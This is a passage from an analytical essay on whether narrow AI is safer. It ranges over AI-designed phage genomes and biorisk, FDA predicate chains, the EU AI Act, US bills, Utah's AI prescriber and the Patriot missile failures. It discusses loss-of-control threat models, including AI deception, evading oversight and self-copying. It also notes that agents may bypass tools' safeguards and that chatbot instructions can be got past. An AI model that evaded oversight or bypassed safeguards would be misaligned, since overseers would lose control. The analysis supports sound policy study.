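In September 2025, Brian Hie, Samuel King and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The paper appeared in *Science* in August 2026. The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. They started from a natural bacteriophage whose genome has fewer than 6,000 letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome.

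The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers selected nearly 300 and built 285 of them, and 16 produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural phage. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, which could eventually lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections.

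The team limited the danger in several ways. The starting phage infects only *E. coli* bacteria, and the models' training data left out viruses that infect people. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the finished phages were also more than 90% similar to existing ones. But Pappas points out that these precautions were largely voluntary. Evo 2 is free to download, and other researchers have already fine-tuned it for other tasks.

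In *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Kovac quotes Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, two public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who call the filtering of the training data commendable but say that further training could partly get around it. They say it is still unclear how easy this would be and how much ability it would restore. The experiments on filtered protein models suggest that the gap in ability left by filtering may not last, though those models predicted the effects of mutations, which is a much smaller task than designing a virus.

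In Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), Hie responds to such worries by arguing that natural pathogens are the greater risk, because people can get and produce them more easily than AI designs. He adds that tools like Evo 2 improve the defences against both. This is a good argument about most people who might want to cause an outbreak today. It is weaker for a skilled group that wants a pathogen not found in nature, and that group would benefit most from better design tools.

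The phage work is stronger evidence than the drug-design study because the team built the designs and some of them worked. There is still a large gap between a small virus that infects bacteria and one that could hurt people. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers don't have a good sense of how quickly models might close that gap, or of how a model's training data affects what it can design.

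### What stands between a design and a weapon

A design on a computer does no damage until somebody makes it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain of steps, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities. It concluded that the evidence available in late 2024 did not support the popular fears about AI and biology. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, raised a similar objection to the drug-design study. She said past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice.

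These laboratory obstacles are much less reassuring about experts who lack only a design than about novices. As an invented example, suppose that a project has four stages, one of which is design, and that it fails if any stage fails. Novices with a 10% chance of success at each stage have a 1 in 10,000 chance overall (0.1⁴), and a perfect design tool would raise this to 1 in 1,000. A team of experts with a 10% chance at design and 80% at each of the other stages has about a 5% chance overall, and the same tool would raise this to 51%. However, there are far fewer such experts than novices, and very few of them want to hurt anyone.

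One of the obstacles, DNA screening, applies whatever software someone has used. A person who wants to build a designed virus usually has to order synthetic DNA, and many suppliers voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft researchers found that these checks missed some AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins, which led to hurried software patches. Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require screening. Screening avoids a weakness of the narrowness argument, because it doesn't depend on any AI system continuing to lack an ability.

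Narrow tools may also be easier to license than general ones. A protein-design model has a limited group of legitimate users, many of whom work for an institution that can vouch for them, while a general assistant takes questions from almost anyone. Urbina and colleagues suggested checking users' credentials before granting access to easily misused models. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework for managed access with risk levels, tiers of access and ways to verify users. Google DeepMind already limits its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a similar option for British regulators, who could require risk assessments for the most worrying tools and restrict full access to people with relevant expertise.

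Licensing comes late for the eight red tools that are already open, but it looks more promising for future tools and perhaps for the most sensitive training data. Zakaria notes that developers can often build a new tool with modest computing power and public data. Restrictions on advanced AI chips might slow down a general model but could fail to stop such a tool. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology would readily help to make a weapon. Waiting for that evidence would avoid burdening useful research needlessly, but more tools would become impossible to recall in the meantime.

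### General agents that operate narrow tools

Biological design tools are hard to use. A user has to pick the right tool, prepare its inputs, often type commands, and interpret results that are not in ordinary language. A general AI agent could do much of this for them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on large language models and found they could select tools and carry out initial interactions with them. The team concluded that this could lower the expertise a user needs, and called for targeted tests of whether agents can also design things.

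Agents had been less reliable on longer jobs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes tests in which agents used protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a series of design steps. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that purpose-built biological tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks, which is a reason for agents to use them. It also reported that some companies had policies limiting public access to agents that use such tools.

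None of this replaces laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted complex tasks in a real laboratory. Access to language models helped them grow cells in fewer attempts and less time. But the researchers concluded that a model's high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much it helps with physical work, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite a written test in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial probably understates how much current ones could help a novice, although handling cells without contaminating them still takes practice.

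So the 2026 evidence supports the claim that agents lower the skill barrier, mainly for computational work, but not that they remove it. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, expects agents to coordinate several tools over longer projects soon, and thinks automated laboratories could lower the barriers further. It also warns that agents may bypass a tool's built-in safeguards, or reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers. That would also weaken licensing.

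These developments also bear on premise 3 (the system will continue to lack the ability or power). The difficulty of using biological tools has acted as a safeguard, much as Claude Code's interface kept most non-programmers from using it. An agent can remove that safeguard without any change to the tool, and the tool's developer may never find out.

### Loss of control and misuse

In misuse, a person intends to do harm and uses an AI system to help. In loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The two kinds of harm need some of the same things, but from different sources:

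| What the harm needs | Source in loss of control | Source in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful aim, or indifference to harm | The AI system | A person |
| Planning over a long period | The AI system | A person, perhaps with help from a general AI |
| Hiding the plan from people who would stop it | The AI system | A person |
| Specialised technical ability | The AI system | Possibly a narrow tool |

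Narrowness is therefore a better answer to loss of control than to misuse. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could contribute to loss of control, including autonomous planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, but a model that can only output molecules or genomes has practically none of them, so premise 2 (this system lacks the ability or power) is easy to defend. In misuse, the person already has most of what the table lists, and a narrow tool becomes dangerous by supplying the one thing missing.

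The case on loss of control rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody has seen one on the scale that Bengio and colleagues describe, so nobody can check their list of abilities against a real example. A system might also gain some of those abilities from training in a single field. For example, one trained only to break into computers might learn to evade monitoring and copy itself. Even simple software can spread out of its author's control, as it did in 1988, when a short program by a student, Robert Morris, spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers before people got rid of it. Narrowness is therefore much more reassuring in a protein model than in a hacking model.

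The experimental evidence on misuse covers only part of the route to harm. It shows that an ability can be dangerous without being broad, but it doesn't establish how likely an attack is. A laboratory that replaces a general model with a specialised biological one could reduce the risk of losing control of its AI but increase the risk of misuse, if the specialised model is better at design and anyone can download it.

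## Regulators' records and legal tests of intended purpose

Licensing of biological design tools is still mostly a proposal, but makers of medical devices have had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what each product is for since the 1970s. The FDA's records therefore show what happens to a stated purpose over many generations of products, including more than 1,300 that use AI.

### Clearance by resemblance

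Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. Roughly, the two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A device with no suitable predicate can go through a longer review called De Novo, after which other makers can use it as their predicate.

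Makers have a good reason to find a predicate. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days through 510(k), which requires a predicate, and 372 days through De Novo, the route for new types of device that have none.

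FDA clearance covers only the uses the maker states. In a letter to the Australian company Annalise-AI, for example, the FDA found its triage software equivalent to an existing device "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". But each cleared device can become the predicate, the device used for comparison, for another. Small differences can add up over a series of clearances until the latest device is very different from the first.

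Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the chains of predicates for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third started from a predicate that contained no AI. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology, which the researchers considered a safety concern. In 2024, Almarie and colleagues found a similar proportion, with no AI in 50 of the 141 different predicates that makers cited (35%).

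A device without AI can be a suitable predicate for one with AI. A program that measures the heart with hand-written rules has the same purpose as one that uses a neural network, and a hospital can compare their measurements directly. But the two may fail in different ways. The network could fail on images from a scanner that was missing from its training data, which no one could predict from the older program's good record.

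### From broken bones to prostate cancer

A change in a device's task is harder to defend than a change in its technology. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced 98 image-reading devices back to their origins. One chain began in 2018 with OsteoDetect, which helps doctors find bone fractures and went through De Novo because it had no predicate. Transpara, software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, was then cleared with OsteoDetect as its predicate. Makers of later breast cancer software and of a device for detecting prostate cancer cited Transpara. In another branch of the same family, a device for detecting collapsed lungs had a fracture detector as its predicate.

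All of these devices mark a suspicious area on a medical image and help a doctor judge it, so when described that generally, they have the same purpose. A stated purpose can therefore stay the same while the actual work changes completely. Youssef and colleagues found that, of about 25 devices that help with diagnosis, ten had a different clinical task from their predicate.

The fracture detector and the cancer detector are separate products, and a maker normally has to test each new device on its own task. In *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, Shrestha (2026), whose consultancy helps companies get devices cleared, writes that the FDA asked "over and over" for evidence of performance on the new part of the body. So the chains are good evidence that equivalence doesn't keep a purpose fixed, but much weaker evidence that the later devices are unsafe.

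Shrestha's search of 1,457 AI records found 85 devices, or about one in 15, whose predicate was for a different region of the body. Some of these are closer to scope extension, because a company was applying its own technology to a new task. For example, the Israeli firm Aidoc relied on its clearance for software that sorts urgent head scans to clear software that looks for neck fractures, free gas in the abdomen and broken ribs. Youssef and colleagues had reported no mismatches among triage devices like these, probably because they compared the type of task, which was always triage, while Shrestha compared the body part.

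The FDA seems to have been stricter about what a device decides than about which part of the body it examines. According to Shrestha, the devices that opened new categories through De Novo all made a new kind of claim, such as predicting the course of a disease or giving a diagnosis without a doctor. A new body part, type of scan or setting never forced a maker into De Novo by itself. The process has therefore done more to keep devices narrow in authority than in subject matter.

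A company can cross even that line in a series of short steps. Shrestha advises companies whose device is too far from any predicate to consider splitting the change into two clearances. The example given is Clarius, which moved from the bladder to the prostate and then to a nerve in the arm, each a seemingly modest change from the last. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen described in industry, except that a regulator examined every step.

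Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI part of a device. That is somewhat reassuring, but a recall depends on someone noticing a fault, and a cancer that the software missed may look like one that any doctor could have missed. AI devices also rarely go through trials that would reveal a pattern of such misses. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a study in which only three of more than 1,300 devices had been tested on whether they improve patients' health.

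The files also omit much of what happens after a sale. Doctors may legally use a cleared device for another purpose, and no new entry appears when they do. Advertising gives a partial view. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance summaries. The two were clearly inconsistent for 12.6% of devices and arguably inconsistent for another 6.7%. But the study examined whether makers advertised AI that the clearance didn't cover, so it doesn't show that 12.6% of devices were performing a different medical task.

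### Plans for change

AI software improves with retraining, but a new 510(k) for each version would take months. The FDA therefore lets the maker submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

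Suppose a company that sells fracture-detection software expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow yearly retraining on images from those scanners if the new version finds at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of test images. If the new version fails this test, the old one stays in use. A plan to add tumour detection would not qualify, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

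This is a direct attempt to support premise 3 (the system will go on lacking the ability or power). It allows for changes to the software, but settles which ones are acceptable, and what evidence each needs, before the company has a finished update it is eager to release. Its weakness is that a plan can cover only the changes someone foresaw. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

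The FDA issued final guidance on the plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025, but few makers use them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an approved plan. The public record showed all four elements the researchers looked for in only 72% of those plans. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans among the devices of 2024 alone (16.7%). Both counts could be right only if 2023 and 2025 together produced 15 plans. The two teams probably counted differently, but both found that most AI devices had no plan.

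A maker without a plan has to decide whether each change is big enough to need a new application. If it decides that a change is minor, it records the reasons in its own files, which outsiders can't easily check. Any unassessed extensions of medical AI are most likely to be in those files, where researchers can't count them.

### When the device contains somebody else's model

Change plans suit a company that trains its own model better than one whose device runs on a foundation model that another company updates. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Hall Render (2026), the paper lists several differences from earlier devices: these devices can accept open-ended requests, do several subtasks and give different answers to similar questions, and they may change when the underlying model does.

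Covington (2026), another law firm, explains that the paper rates risk on two scales. One runs from software that only gives information to software that acts on its own. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Neither scale measures the breadth of the model. A broad model that summarises notes for a doctor could rank well below a specialised one that adjusts a drug dose by itself. That is sensible for medical errors, since a narrow model can also make most of them.

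The FDA also raises the idea of testing a device's competence somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on standard problems and then in clinical use. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that monitoring after release might have to cover the foundation model as well as the device maker's software. A model developer could submit a file about its model for device makers to use, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe.

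According to the FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is little to regulate for now.

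Companies may not wait for new rules before putting broad models inside devices with a narrow stated purpose. In *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage*, Shrestha (2025) argues that triage is probably the best route to clearance for foundation models, and describes the pattern as a "constrained shell" around a "generalist core". The FDA would assess the shell, and a later application could widen the shell with little change to the core.

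### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies the same idea far beyond medicine. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a company can't register a product for one job and advertise it for another. A system meant for screening job applicants or judging who should get a loan, for example, is *high-risk*, and its provider must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed before sale.

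A system in one of the listed high-risk areas can be exempt from the main duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" such as sorting incoming documents into categories. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document that decision, so a mistake may go unnoticed until a regulator asks about it.

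The rules require more than a test at release. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change plans are similar.

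The first half of that definition matters for cases like Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot. Tessa's stated purpose did not change when its supplier upgraded it to generate its own replies. If Tessa had been a high-risk system under the Act, the supplier could not have relied on the unchanged purpose, because the upgrade affected the accuracy and risk controls that an assessor would have examined.

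Article 25 covers customers who change a system's purpose. For example, a shop might buy an assistant to answer questions about deliveries, and its manager might later set it up to rank job applicants. The assistant was not high-risk before, but recruitment is a high-risk use, so the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties the original supplier would have had. The supplier must give the shop the necessary information and technical help, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system.

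This makes the person who changed the system's purpose responsible, which is clearly better than having the two sides dispute who authorised what, as NEDA and its supplier did. But it works only if the shop realises that it has changed anything. A manager who pastes a few CVs into a chat window may not think of this as building a recruitment system, and it is unclear how much casual use a court would treat as a change of purpose. A supplier can also easily protect itself with one sentence in its terms.

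Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever product a model ends up in. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes the computing threshold can still fall outside the category if it does too few things, such as only transcribing speech or playing games. The Commission judges whether a model is narrow by what it can do, so a general-purpose model remains one in law even if a shop restricts it to questions about deliveries.

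The guidelines are less helpful about modified models. A company that retrains someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold reasonably spares small firms from paperwork, but it is a poor way to detect returning skills. As a share of the original training, it is more than 3,000 times the retraining that restored medical knowledge in the most durable of Glarou and Jaggi's models.

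Hardly any cases yet show how the rules on high-risk systems work. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement did not change the Act's basic approach to purpose, but for now the FDA's files remain much better evidence of how well a purpose test works in practice.

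### Two American bills and one help assistant

Two bills in the US Congress would replace the maker's stated purpose with a test of what a system can do, in very different ways. *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, a draft on Senator Marsha Blackburn's website, would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. The draft exempts services whose responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and that cannot respond on a range of topics outside "a narrow specified purpose".

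Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence instead. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their September 2026 bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

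A shop's help assistant would fare differently under the two, depending on how the shop built it:

| Version of the assistant | Duty of care under Blackburn's draft | Ban under Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from replies that people wrote in advance | No, because it writes nothing new | No |
| Runs on a small model that can discuss only the shop's goods | Probably exempt | No |
| Runs on a leading general model, with instructions that customers can get past | Yes | Possible |
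| Runs on the same model, behind a filter that nobody has got past | Probably exempt | Possible |

The filter determines the outcome under Blackburn's draft but has no effect under the other bill. Her test covers the whole service, and its key word is "unable". An assistant is able to write code if a cleverly worded request gets it to do so, even if it usually refuses. A strict reading would therefore deny the exemption to most assistants that rely on instructions alone, given how often such instructions failed in the experiments by Lei and colleagues. A court might read the test more loosely, since the draft gives no failure rate and doesn't explain what a contextualised reply is. The draft's general definitions and its duty-of-care title also don't define "developer", so it is unclear whether the duty would fall on the shop, the company that made the model or both.

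A more basic problem is that the exemption lets narrowness substitute for care. Tessa's dangerous diet advice was about food and body image, well within its specified purpose. A chatbot limited to those topics might qualify for the exemption and still do the same harm. Under premise 1, the harm needs some ability or power, but here the only ability needed is the one the chatbot is supposed to have.

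Under Sanders and Casar's test, whether the ban covered the shop's assistant would depend on the underlying model, regardless of the shop's restrictions. This fits premise 3 much better, because an owner can delete a system prompt in seconds. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, a shop assistant running on Astra might be illegal under the bill even if it had only ever discussed parcels.

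The summary gives no measure of "easily". The experiments on removed skills suggest possible measures, such as the cost of the change or the amount of retraining it needs. By those measures, deleting an instruction would be trivial, while turning Stockfish into something that can write and plan would mean building a new system.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill bans systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done. The full text also covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Schlangen points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate such research and hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing AI. He adds that the criminal penalties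 cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The list of traits also means that being narrow would not always be a defence. A specialised programming model that greatly accelerated AI research could be illegal even if it could do little else. This is consistent with the evidence that ability in a single field can make a system dangerous, but it means the bill is not simply a ban on generality.

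Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). This objection has some force even for people who want only narrow products, because many of those products now start from a general model. A ban that removed the leading models would leave the product makers with smaller or older ones. But the objection doesn't rebut the sponsors' main claim that nobody can yet control what the leading models might become.

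### A prescriber with a short list

Regulators can also limit what a system may do without judging how much it knows. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, comes as a capsule, so the AI can't prescribe it even if it misjudges a case.

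This is narrow authority, and it holds even if the model knows about every drug in the pharmacy. It doesn't prevent errors within the list, or a failure to recognise that a rash is something other than acne. For those, Utah relies on doctors, whose involvement shrinks in stages:

| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
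| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

Karnofsky expected this kind of loosening. But in Utah the stages were fixed beforehand, so the company can't quietly drop a doctor because business is good.

The first stage is short, though, so a clean record there would rule out only fairly common errors. An AI that made a serious mistake with one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of making none in the first 100 patients, and about an 8% chance of making none in the first 500. With no mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and with none in 500, about 0.6%. These figures assume that the doctors notice every mistake. The risk may well be acceptable for mild skin treatments, but the same thresholds would be far too low for drugs that can kill.

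The count also measures experience with a particular system. If a company replaced the underlying model after patient 450, the earlier cases would be little evidence of how the new one performs, and the safest course would be to restart the count. A good record is also limited to the medicines on the list. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, so adding such medicines would be an obvious next step for an acne prescriber with a good record, but a record built on skin creams would be weak evidence for adding them.

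## Accident and programme records: military systems given new missions

Utah decided in advance how its AI prescriber's authority would grow. Armed forces often can't do that, because in a war they may have to give a system a new task within weeks. Two of the best-documented cases of a changed mission, the Patriot missile system and the warship USS Vincennes, involve conventional software rather than AI. Project Maven does use AI, but much of its record is still secret.

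### Patriot against Scud missiles, 1991

Engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about 1,500 mph. Each battery was meant to move often to avoid detection, running for only a few hours at each site. The Gulf War changed both conditions, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Patriot now had to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 mph, and its batteries stayed in place to guard bases and cities. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

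The Army had prepared Patriot for the new target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, says that upgrades from 1988 gave it a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles. However, according to *Deadly Round-Off Error*, the Army had only three of the newer PAC-2 interceptors when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Engineers modified the software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, but they paid much less attention to the longer running time.

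When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. It begins 0.000110011001100 and never ends. The computer had only 24 bits for the number, so it dropped the rest. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, worked out the stored value in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*:

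0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. There are 3,600,000 ticks in 100 hours, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
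| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot would lose a Scud after about 20 hours, and by 100 hours the shift was five times as large. (These distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 mph, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses a second apart, the result would be wrong by about a millionth of a second, however long the battery had been running. The errors did not cancel because engineers had added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot track fast missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate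 one, and the result was off by the full 0.34 seconds.

So a partly installed improvement for the new mission had made a harmless old inaccuracy dangerous. A test of the new conversion by itself would have found nothing wrong. The mistake would probably have gone unnoticed in Patriot's original mission too. With an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph and a battery running for four hours, the shift would have been about 9 metres. The Scud's speed multiplied that by 2.5, and 100 hours of running multiplied it by 25. The longer running time increased the shift far more than the faster target did, although it was a much less obvious change of mission.

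On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users were not running their batteries for that long, but they still fixed the software and released it on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Nobody had used the Israeli data to work out a limit, although a shift of 20% in eight hours implies 50% in 20 hours, the point at which Patriot loses its target. Turning a battery off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

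A rival explanation for the deaths is that Patriot was poor at hitting Scuds. Skeel mentions serious doubts about its ability to do so, and an accurate clock might only have allowed the battery to fire and miss. But the clock error explains why it never fired. The case is an analogy for premise 3 (the system will go on lacking the dangerous ability or power), since Patriot lost an ability it needed rather than gaining one it shouldn't have had. It shows how a reassessment can cover the obvious part of a new mission and miss another part.

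### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's decision rules came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at much lower altitudes, where the sky was more crowded and misidentification was more likely.

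The Army's early studies of Patriot suggested that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. His 1992 paper summarising the known problems with automation had no effect.

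The Army then reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air. This resembles the drift Rasmussen described, with each cut looking safe because nothing had yet gone wrong.

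Patriot was assigned a narrower job in the 2003 Iraq war than its designers had planned. Its role was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The narrow assignment did not protect the aircraft crews because the software determined what counted as a missile.

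The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile when it began to descend. The classification criteria were very broad because the Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was flying. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to act quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

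Commanders then tried to narrow Patriot's authority by putting the launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The standby rule limited what the system could do, but it depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in.

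The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. There were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine missile engagements, so nearly everything in the air was friendly. With dozens of batteries in use, Patriot had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million opportunities, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of a shooting each time would lead to two shootings on average.

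Other causes had little to do with the new mission. The coalition's main electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and US Central Command emphasised this failure in its account of the accident, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol suspected a problem with how Patriot interpreted the identification signals. The British inquiry seems the most convincing on the Tornado because it examined the aircraft's data recorder and found that several failures had contributed. Either a working identification signal or tighter criteria for what counted as a missile would have prevented that shooting.

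After the second shooting, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could hit before crews got permission to fire. No more missiles came, so the restriction led to no losses. It would have been much harder to keep under heavy attack, when people would most want to restore the crews' authority.

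### USS Vincennes, 1988

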